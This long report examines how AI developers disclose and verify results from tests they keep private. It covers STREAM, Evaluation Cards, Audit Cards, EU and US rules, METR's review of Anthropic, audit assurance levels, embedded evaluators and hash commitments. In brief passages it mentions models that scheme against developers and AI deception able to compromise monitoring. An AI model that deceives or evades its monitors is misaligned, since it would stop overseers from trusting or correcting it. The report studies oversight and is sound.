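The best evidence that developers report accurately comes from Epoch AI, which compared its own GPQA Diamond scores for eight models with the published ones and found no significant difference. It concluded that systematic overestimation seems to be rare. It also found no sign that developers had inflated their scores by taking a majority vote over many attempts.

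However, six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's. One of the two lower scores was a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed, so it wasn't strictly self-reported. The published scores for the other seven models were 1.1 points higher on average. If the errors are independent, Epoch AI's standard errors give a 95% interval of about −1 to 3 points for this average excess. Self-reported scores may therefore be slightly inflated on average, but large average inflation is very unlikely. The check is less sensitive for any one model, because an excess of about 4 points or less would not have been statistically significant.

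Epoch AI's check can't detect contamination. If a developer trained its model on the GPQA questions, the score would be too high in both the developer's run and Epoch AI's. Agreement between the two scores is evidence that the developer ran the test and reported the result properly, but not that the model would do as well on new questions.

On FrontierMath, a harder test with more ways to run it, o3's reported scores differed widely. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a score of about 25%, when other models were at 2% or less. Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had used more computing power and a different version of the model, and the set of problems had also changed. OpenAI's original chart included a lower score, close to Epoch AI's, for a less generous set-up. The 25% was a real result, but people who saw the headline would have expected much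 more from the model they could use.

Epoch AI could find this discrepancy because it had built the benchmark and could run it on the model OpenAI released. If OpenAI had written the test and kept it private, the public would have had only the 25% figure.

Accurate scores can also mislead if a developer chooses which ones to publish. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and the differences between their scores on 20 tests vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer that publishes only the ten tests most favourable to its model will show an average lead of about 4 points. The contrast between DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's could partly reflect such selection, although DeepSeek may just have reported the tests that others usually report.

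Developers sometimes publish tests on which their own models lose. scaling01 reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beats Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but beats Fable 5 on only 12. Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 below Fable 5, so Moonshot's selection gave readers the right order for those two models.

Z.ai's selection was less informative. The company claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, while CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai published no results on hacking, so its readers missed evidence of a possible danger, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

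A developer's record on public tests such as GPQA is only a partial reason to trust its scores on private ones. GPQA is easy to run, so the developer knows that others will soon check its score and will notice if a report leaves it out. Outsiders cannot repeat a private test, and they may not know it exists unless the developer mentions it. The developer also has more choice over prompts, attempts and marking, and on a test of dangerous capabilities it may even prefer a low score. A good record on public tests makes outright fabrication less likely, but it is weak evidence of how the developer makes those choices.

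## What should developers disclose about a test they keep private?

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, is the most detailed proposal for what developers should disclose about their tests. McCaslin and colleagues revised their drafts after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and published the standard with a template for developers to fill in. They think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to fields such as hacking.

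### How STREAM works

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and misuse scenario the test concerns, the scores that would rule the capability in or out, a sample item |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of items, answer format, origin of the answer key, details of the human markers or the autograder |
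| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, margins of error, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were and how they did, or why there were none |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, disagreements |

Not every criterion applies to every test. Three apply only to tests with human markers and three only to tests with autograders, so none of these six apply to multiple-choice tests. Another three apply if the developer compares the model with people, and two if it doesn't. Therefore, 23 criteria apply to a test with written answers, human markers and a human baseline, and 19 apply to a multiple-choice test without a human baseline.

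Each criterion has a minimum and a higher level for full credit. A report gets one point if it includes everything in the minimum and all or most of the higher level, and half a point if it includes only the minimum. A report that is missing part of the minimum normally gets nothing, even if it includes some details from the higher level. Reviewers grade each test in the report separately, but they can grade the interpretation of results once for the whole report.

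McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They added the half point only to recognise incomplete efforts made in good faith. Because all criteria carry the same weight, a total can mislead. A report that forecasts the next model's abilities but omits the number of items could get the same total as one that gives the number of items but no forecast, even though the second would be much more useful for interpreting a model's score. Readers should therefore look at the grade for each criterion.

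McCaslin and colleagues require all the information to be in a single document, so that readers don't miss anything important. A model report fails this criterion if it leaves out human scores that the benchmark's makers published in their own paper. The rule adds little work for a developer when a test is private, since often no other paper describes it.

STREAM also assesses only the quality of the reporting. A developer could write five poor questions, have one unqualified person mark the answers, and get credit for describing all of this accurately. The description would still be useful, because readers would know to ignore the result. But a high STREAM grade isn't evidence that a test is good or that a model is safe, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it that way.

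### The facts that matter most for a hidden test

Someone reading about a public benchmark can look up missing details. For a hidden test, these are probably the most important things a developer can disclose:

| Fact | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | How many the model attempted | How many the whole test has, and how the evaluator chose the subset |
| Format | The type of answer | Unusual scoring rules, and any changes to the method that the test's designer recommends |
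| Sample item | One item and answer, redacted if necessary | Whether it is typical in difficulty and relevance |
| Answer key | Who wrote it, with their qualifications | How anyone checked it, and what happened to ambiguous questions |
| Human marking | Markers' qualifications, outline of their instructions, whether they marked blind and broadly agreed | Number of markers per answer, how they settled disagreements, a measure of agreement |
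| Autograder | Which model, outline of its instructions, whether anyone validated it | Changes to the model, an example prompt, agreement with human or other graders |
| Set-up | Model version, safeguards, prompts, tools, sampling method | Limits on time or tokens, sampling settings, how the evaluator developed the prompts |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error, with its confidence level | Number of runs |
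| Human baseline | Number of people, qualifications, scores, time and resources | Recruitment, motivation, margin of error, differences from the model's test |
| Conclusion | What results could have changed it | Whether the developer registered this beforehand |

Readers can learn a lot about a test from a sample question, but only if it is typical. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that 20% or 80% of the questions need reasoning. If the developer draws a question at random and it needs reasoning, the odds become four to one in favour of 80%. If the developer picks the question to make the test look impressive, the reader learns almost nothing about the rest. STREAM doesn't require a random choice, so readers have to trust the developer's statement that the question is representative. It would be better, and no more work, for the developer to draw the question at random and say so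 in the report.

The last row of the table is probably the hardest for developers. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, an invented company registers five conditions with government institutes before testing, and will move its model to a higher risk level if at least three are met. The conditions include scores above the expert average on two or more benchmarks, an improvement of at least 30 percentage points in what novices achieve, and successful attacks on the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts. After the tests, anyone who trusts the reported results can check, without seeing any questions, whether the company followed its own rule.

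Reed and colleagues acknowledge that companies may prefer a more holistic judgement while the science is immature. They suggest that the developer register a set of results that would *indicate* a higher risk. The developer could later depart from this set if it explains why.

Most of these facts fit in a short paragraph. In the following specimen, the test and all the numbers are invented:

> The test has 150 short-answer questions about why routine laboratory procedures fail. Sixty are factual, and 90 require working out a cause. Two biologists with doctorates wrote the answers, and a third checked them. An autograder marked the responses and agreed with a biologist on 92% of a random sample (kappa 0.83). Nobody who trains our models has seen the questions. We ran the released model once, without safeguards and with web search. It answered 93 questions correctly (62%, 95% interval 54–69%):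 49 of the factual ones and 44 of the others. Twenty specialists with internet access and four hours averaged 55%. Before the test, we told a government institute that we would apply stricter safeguards if the model reached 75%.

A reader can now see that the model scores about as well as the specialists, that it is much better at facts (82%) than at diagnosis (49%), and that its score is unlikely to have fallen below 75% by chance. They would still want a sample question, the prompts, and the specialists' scores on each type of question. The specimen doesn't reveal anything about an individual question.

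Two of its details go beyond what STREAM requires. None of the 28 criteria requires separate scores by skill or difficulty. Without them, a reader who knew that 90 of the 150 questions required diagnosis could conclude only that the model got between 33 and 90 of those right. STREAM also has no criterion on contamination or on who has seen the questions, although a developer must describe its role if it helped create the test. Both details matter more for hidden tests than for public ones, and a future version of STREAM should probably add criteria for them.

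### How model reports measure up

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports, which came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Two of them graded most tests independently, and then all three met to settle disagreements. They also sent their grades to the companies for comment. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion meant but were also judging others by their own standard.

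Reed and colleagues count 23 criteria, presumably because several of the 28 are alternatives. For 16 of them, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one report met it in full. No report included the other seven, among them sample questions, full details of elicitation and concrete conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusions.

The figure of 16 combines the best parts of all three reports, and no single test came close. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its version of ProtocolQA, and 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Developers could therefore improve their reports a lot by copying what the others disclose, or just by repeating details from a benchmark's original paper.

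Of OpenAI's two tests, ProtocolQA is based on a public benchmark, and the long-form questions, which OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific, are private. OpenAI disclosed less about the private test, even though readers had no other source of information on it. Anthropic's best-documented test, LAB-Bench, was also public. This is too little evidence to establish a pattern, but it suggests that developers don't make up for keeping questions private by describing the test more fully.

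Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report was probably worse. They had the impression that reporting was improving and called for others to repeat the exercise with newer models.

Later assessments have mostly measured something different. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), for example, scored the public documentation of 50 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4. Three AI models voted on whether the documentation covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

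Anthropic scored 80% for transparency but met fewer than half of the criteria in Reed and colleagues' comparison, probably mainly because the transparency scale is so broad. It covers topics from energy use to child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together account for 5 points out of 100. A developer could earn those points with a long passage about its biology tests without giving the number of questions in any of them. A high overall transparency score is therefore weak evidence that readers can interpret a particular test result.

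*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares system cards from several companies. It argues that these documents have become part of how companies answer to the public for a model, even when the public doesn't see the evidence that mattered most in the companies' decisions about it.

Some reports from 2026 show progress on some criteria. Anthropic reported the number, background and time limit of the people who took Dyno Therapeutics' RNA task, which would satisfy much of what STREAM requires for a human baseline. OpenAI disclosed how many experimental results Bio-Probe contains and what kind of answer the model had to give. But statements of what would change a developer's conclusion are still hard to find, as the debate about Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons showed.

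OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* gives a good example of disclosing how typical a test's items are. One of its private tests measures whether a model's responses comply with OpenAI's content rules. OpenAI explains that the conversations represent challenging examples from real use, that it built the test around cases its existing models handled imperfectly, and that the error rates don't reflect average use. Without this explanation, readers could easily assume that they do.

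Developers should disclose how a test's questions were chosen, because the selection can make a new model look like progress when it isn't. If the writers chose questions because an older model failed them, that model starts at a disadvantage. A new model that was equally good overall but had different weaknesses would score higher. For most private tests, readers can't tell whether this has happened, because they don't know how the writers chose the questions.

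Outside evaluators can disclose such facts too. In a report on OpenAI models, SecureBio explains that its question-and-answer tests require the model either to select every correct option or to write an answer, which SecureBio grades with a rubric. The Future of Life Institute describes a system card that mentions 23 private hacking challenges, developed jointly with the security company Irregular, and names their categories and the tools the model could use. Anyone who claims the number or format of private tasks is too sensitive to publish would have to explain why these organisations could publish such details.

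### What Evaluation Cards and Audit Cards add

Other researchers have proposed standards with different aims. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a website that gathers published results automatically and shows readers what is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. (It is separate from *EvalCards*, by Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, which proposes a short evaluation summary.)

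Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For most tests, they counted only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum response length. Both were missing in well over 90% of cases. For tests in which a model acts as an agent, they also looked for information such as the limits on each run, which was missing every time. On 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, the developers' records included none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for outside evaluators.

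These figures show how rarely people can rerun a published test exactly, but they may still be able to interpret its score. A record with both settings would pass this check even if it didn't give the number of questions, and readers of a well-described multiple-choice result may not mind if the temperature is missing. Readers can't rerun a hidden test, so the settings mainly help them judge whether the evaluator made a serious effort.

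They also found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the desired documentation (three of 28 fields), but this figure reflects gaps in the collection as well as gaps in reporting. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the database that supplies most of the background information. For the other two thirds, fields may be empty because the software had no record to read, even if the benchmark's makers described it well elsewhere.

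In 98.2% of cases, only one party had reported a model's score on a benchmark, so readers can seldom compare two independent measurements. That party is often an outside leaderboard rather than the developer. Of 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measure, 52% differed by more than the 5% threshold that Ghosh and colleagues use as a warning sign. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold ignores the number of questions. Still, if scores on public benchmarks often disagree, a single score on a private one deserves some caution.

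*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the people and organisations behind an evaluation. Its checklist covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. It also calls for evaluators to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

One study graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which includes payment and conflicts of interest. Only three reports had anything on integrity, and they mostly described the contracts of human baseline participants, not those of the evaluators.

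This information can change how much weight a hidden test deserves. For example, even a perfect description of FrontierMath's format and marking wouldn't have revealed that OpenAI had paid for it. Staufer and colleagues also want evaluators to state when a result expires, such as after a substantial amount of further training, but none of the 20 reports did. Without an expiry condition, people can keep citing an old score indefinitely, even after the developer stops reporting results on that test.

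| | STREAM | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can a reader understand and scrutinise this test? | Who ran the evaluation, and under what conditions? | What is missing from published results, and do they agree? |
| Scope | Chemical and biological benchmarks | All kinds of AI evaluation | Public evaluation results in general |
| Who supplies the information | The developer or evaluator | The evaluator | Mostly software that reads existing sources |
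| Gap it fills for a hidden test | Items, marking, set-up, baseline, conclusion | Independence, payment, access, expiry | Separate scores for parts of a test, disagreements between reporters |

STREAM is the best starting point for a private test because it covers most of what determines a score's meaning. Developers could also disclose the evaluator's access and payment, as in Audit Cards, and link each score to a specific part of the benchmark where the source provides one, as in Evaluation Cards. The wider framework behind Evaluation Cards also covers contamination, though the website has little information about how evaluators prepared a test.

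Software can automatically collect facts that a developer scattered across a paper, a blog post and a system card, but it can't recover the number of questions in a private test if nobody published it.

### Are the objections convincing?

Developers have understandable reasons for disclosing less than these proposals recommend. Reed and colleagues suspect that developers omit sample questions because of concerns about security and contamination, and omit elicitation details because they could help attackers or competitors. Redaction can address some of these concerns, and STREAM doesn't penalise it if an independent party has seen the redacted details and issues an attestation.

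Redaction works less well when the hazardous part of an item also makes it informative. If a question is difficult because it combines methods in an unusual way, readers can't judge its difficulty with the methods blacked out. The developer could instead publish a harmless question of the same type and similar difficulty, along with the model's success rate on both questions. Contamination is a smaller obstacle, since publishing a single question barely affects a test.

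*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of detail that companies should give outside evaluators about their internal tests. At the lowest level, evaluators learn only what the company asserts about its results and methods. At the middle level, they get the number of items, confidence intervals and a description of the method, and at the highest, they get full reports. This seems too cautious about the middle level, because disclosing the number of items isn't dangerous in the way that disclosing full transcripts may be.

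A more practical problem is that writing everything down takes time, and evaluators are often under heavy time pressure before a release. Staufer and colleagues concede that extra reporting may be hard for small organisations. Mamirov and colleagues add that the necessary information is spread across engineering, safety and communications teams, and that developers face several competing templates.

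McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the burden of reporting by asking mainly for facts that a careful evaluator already has. When they wrote their own examples, a few sentences were enough for many criteria. A developer can also have an outside supplier fill in the parts about the questions and the answer key. If the developer has run the test properly, the report probably takes a few hours to write. It takes much longer if nobody recorded the settings or checked the autograder, but those omissions are also flaws in the test itself.

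Some STREAM criteria would require expensive new work, such as recruiting experts for a baseline. Developers who don't run an expert baseline can explain why and provide another comparison. They can also get full credit for explaining why they didn't test the model under other conditions or validate the autograder. This keeps down the cost of meeting the standard, but it also lets a developer score well with limited testing if it justifies what it left out.

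This raises the worry that disclosure will become box-ticking. McCaslin and colleagues anticipated this and replaced vague questions with specific ones. A developer can answer "How was the test developed?" with a meaningless paragraph. A more specific question is "Did anyone review the answer key independently?", which has a yes or no answer. Five people also tried a late draft on two model reports to find where the wording needed to be clearer. Some judgement is still needed, and Reed and colleagues had to settle a few disagreements by vote.

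Specific questions make it harder to give empty answers, but they don't prevent false ones. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a checklist can't verify what evaluators write on it. But a false statement is riskier for a developer when it is specific. Nobody can refute a company's claim that it "carefully validated" its marking, but if the company falsely writes that its autograder agreed with experts on 92% of answers, a regulator, auditor or former employee can later show that it didn't.

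Ghosh and colleagues object that new forms and checklists duplicate effort, and point out that this kind of documentation has never been widely adopted. Under voluntary standards, a developer also gains little by disclosing more than its competitors, because detailed reports give critics more to criticise. This is a reason to consider whether the law should require developers to disclose some of these facts.

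### What the law requires

In 2025, Staufer and colleagues examined 21 regulations, company policies and other frameworks. Only eight required or recommended disclosing matters such as conflicts of interest, and only two covered the evaluators' access and resources. The rules have developed since then, and three matter most for leading AI companies.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories must give a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models, before putting a model on the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's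 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

The report to the AI Office must contain much of what a reader needs to interpret a score. The Code calls for all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with descriptions of the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and comparisons with human baselines where applicable. It also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This is stricter than STREAM, which accepts a single item chosen by the developer. If at least half the questions in a large test were reasoning questions, the chance that five random items included none of them would be at most about 3%.

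The public gets much less, because companies publish only a summarised version, and only to the extent needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks. This version includes high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and companies can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. A company could meet this requirement without publishing the number of questions in any test. The EU has therefore mostly solved the problem for its regulator, but not for outside researchers or journalists.

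California's SB 53 is binding and has been in force since 1 January 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building* records. In an analysis of the bill, the California Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. According to the law firm ZwillGen, all developers of frontier models must publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, when they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and disclose whether third-party evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card.

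SB 53 allows developers to redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must tell readers what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years.

The duty to justify redactions is of limited help with hidden tests, because SB 53 requires a summary of risk assessments but doesn't specify how much detail about each test to include. A developer that leaves the number of questions or the marking method out of its summary has nothing to redact, and so probably nothing to justify. The duty would have more effect if the law listed the facts a summary must contain, because a developer would then have to publish each one or explain its absence.

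SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This prohibition could apply to a developer that cited a low test score as evidence of safety while knowing that a faulty set-up had caused it. It is less likely to apply to a developer that reports an accurate score but leaves out the context.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not appear to require developers to publish the facts needed to interpret a score. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have required them to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Those records would have covered nearly everything in STREAM, but developers would not have had to publish them. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's.

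All three sets of rules also cover models that a company uses internally, often for weeks or months before any release, and require reports on the risks of that use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) offers a common format for these reports. It would reserve some indicators, such as those about insider threats, mainly for confidential submission to regulators.

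None of these rules guarantees that the public will learn the number of items, the answer format or a human baseline. A regulator could fix much of this without demanding any test questions, by requiring large developers to fill in something like STREAM's template for every test they cite in a safety decision. Developers could still redact hazardous details, but they would have to mark each redaction and give a reason for it.

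## How can a result be checked while the test stays secret?

Even if a developer fills in every line of STREAM's template, readers have to take its word for the figures. In the invented example above, the developer reported 93 correct answers on a private test of 150 questions. A sceptic might doubt that the model got 93 right, that the developer chose its threshold before seeing the score, or that the questions test what the developer claims. No single method settles all three doubts.

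### Publishing a random sample

The simplest check is to publish a few items. The developer numbers all 150 items and announces the total score. It then picks ten numbers, ideally using a random source it doesn't control, such as the next national lottery draw. It publishes those ten items with the answer key, the model's full responses and the marks.

The responses are as useful as the questions because readers can see whether the model refused, reached a length limit or lost a mark for a correct answer in an unexpected form. Ten random items would include at least one marking error 89% of the time if 20% of all marks were wrong, and 40% of the time if 5% were wrong.

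Ten items are a poor check on the total, though. If the model got six of them right, the 95% interval would run from about 31% to 83%. Readers also have to trust that the ten items were in the test. Each release uses up items too, so a developer that published ten new ones with every model would run out after 15 models. It also can't publish hazardous items, so someone else has to check those privately.

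### Attestation by an independent party

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, accepts an attestation in place of any detail that a developer reasonably believes is too sensitive to publish, including evidence of how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's abilities. The developer gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and confirms in the model report that it has done so.

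How much an attestation proves depends on its wording. "We have received the 150 questions" is evidence only that the questions exist. A more useful statement (also invented) would still keep the questions secret: "We chose 30 of the 150 questions at random and marked the model's answers ourselves. We disagreed with two of the developer's marks. In our judgement, 19 of the 30 questions require diagnosis." From this, a reader can estimate that between 2% and 21% of all the marks are disputable, and conclude that the test probably does contain a lot of diagnosis.

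Readers have to trust that the independent party is honest and knows the subject, often with little information about either. Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues graded, 12 gave some details of the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background.

### What one outside review could and couldn't confirm

A reviewer with more time and access can examine the developer's whole argument. METR did this in spring 2026 for a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its own staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met this threshold.

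Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring of the pace of research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that five of the 16 people surveyed at first gave answers that pointed to a higher risk, as Anthropic had disclosed. Anthropic then contacted the five to clarify. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no.

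A flaw in the question itself was more serious than the miscount. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so Anthropic's summary would have been the same if all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model would be able to replace a researcher. METR also objected that the survey's wording might nudge people towards low answers, since one table covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see". An outsider with only the summary couldn't have known any of this.

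METR was able to confirm that Anthropic's summaries generally matched the evidence it received. It couldn't fully check the follow-up conversations, because Anthropic provided only summaries of them. It didn't review the report's chapters on chemical and biological weapons, or whether Anthropic was right to keep the private evidence private. (In an earlier review of a report on sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) did read the unredacted text and judge the redactions.)

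METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said the company's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it had automated a risky field. A reviewer working before the release would not have had evidence from use.

The review took about two months, from early March to early May, and the model had been public since February. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It didn't do so and removed nothing, but readers can't know how many critical reviews a company suppresses. In this case, METR was at least free to tell people that a review was under way, so they could have noticed if it was never published. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

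METR (2026) published two versions and recommends the original. The updated version leaves out the miscount because METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

### Government institutes with their own hidden items

A government institute can also run its own held-out test instead of using the developer's, as CAISI did with PortBench. This gives readers a second measurement of the model's ability but doesn't check the developer's figure. If a developer reported a low score on its biology test and an institute found a high score on its own test, readers couldn't tell whether the cause was the developer's elicitation, its marking or a difference between the tests. They can't inspect the institute's items either. Agreement between two institutes in different countries would be more convincing, because they are less likely to share the same mistakes or political interests.

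Government institutes can ask for more access than ordinary users get. In some pilots, they have read models' written reasoning and companies' internal documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless argues against relying mainly on governments, which struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with the industry. An institute can also stop publishing, as CAISI reportedly did this autumn.

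### Audits with stated levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do most of the auditing under public supervision. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much to trust an auditor's approval. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | How the auditor checks | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
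| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Runs its own private tests and reads selected documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the tested model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Has full access and monitors continuously | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
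| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Adds tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

For someone reading a summary result, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2, because the auditor starts repeating the developer's own tests at AAL-2. The auditor can still miss errors because it repeats only a sample of the tests. Suppose a company reports 20 tests and the auditor repeats five at random. If one of the 20 scores is wrong, the auditor has a 25% chance of finding it. If four are wrong, it has a 72% chance of finding at least one.

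In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and would be able to reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year, but that the two higher levels were not yet feasible. They also warned that audits at the two lower levels are better at finding honest mistakes than fraud. Still, most of the errors described so far in this report were honest mistakes, such as faulty answer keys and a miscounted survey.

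Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free from commercial influence. The collapses of Enron and Wirecard in accounting scandals show what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would be expected to draw an unfavourable conclusion.

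Most of these checks are still voluntary, but Illinois will require audits from 2028. The audits' usefulness to people reading results from secret tests will depend on whether auditors have to examine the tests themselves or only confirm that the company followed its own written procedures.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues that outside evaluators need such access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release, although some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using the model internally.

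Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. These terms are clearly better than those of the spring review.

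The terms are weaker in chemistry and biology, where hidden tests are most common. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest of the company's three tiers of access. It is the evaluator best placed to judge the biology tests, but it can investigate only narrow questions and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

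OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, adds that the team may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised and selected.

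In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further conditions. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI issues a formal "attestation". This means the company's own confirmation, almost the reverse of the word's meaning in STREAM. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. He seems right on these terms, because employees don't normally need permission to talk to their colleagues.

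Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are another concern. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and acknowledged that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

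OpenAI's first assessments test whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work. They don't check its biology scores, so the involvement of outside evaluators isn't evidence that every figure in OpenAI's next model report is correct.

### Fixing the test in advance with a hash

All the methods so far depend on trusting someone. Cryptography can remove some of that need. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. With SHA-256, a common standard, the string has 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one or to work out an unknown file from its string. A developer can use this to commit itself to a test without showing it:

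1. Before testing, it puts the items, the answer key, the marking rules and the threshold in a file, along with a long random number.
2. It computes the hash and publishes it with the date.
3. After testing, it gives the file to an auditor, or to everyone once the test is no longer in use.
4. The auditor computes the hash again. If the two match, the developer hasn't changed anything since the published date.

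The random number prevents guessing. If a developer hashed only a threshold for a 33-question test, anyone could hash all 34 possible thresholds and see which one matched.

A commitment is very easy to make, but a developer could get around it by publishing separate hashes for thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and later revealing whichever was convenient. A public register that allowed only one entry per test would prevent this. A hash also doesn't prove that the model took the test or that anyone marked it honestly.

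Hashes also make the random sample harder to manipulate. If the developer publishes a separate hash for each of its 150 items before the lottery draw, it can't swap an awkward item for a more impressive one afterwards. It can hash the model's responses and marks in the same way. Readers can then check that the ten published items were in the test, though they still have to trust that the developer used the same file for the score.

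### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a secure enclave, which even the computer's owner can't normally look into. This helps when an outside evaluator doesn't want to reveal its test items and the developer doesn't want to reveal its model. Both inspect and agree on the testing program. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted items. The program runs the test and releases only the score, and the chip signs a statement that identifies the program it ran.

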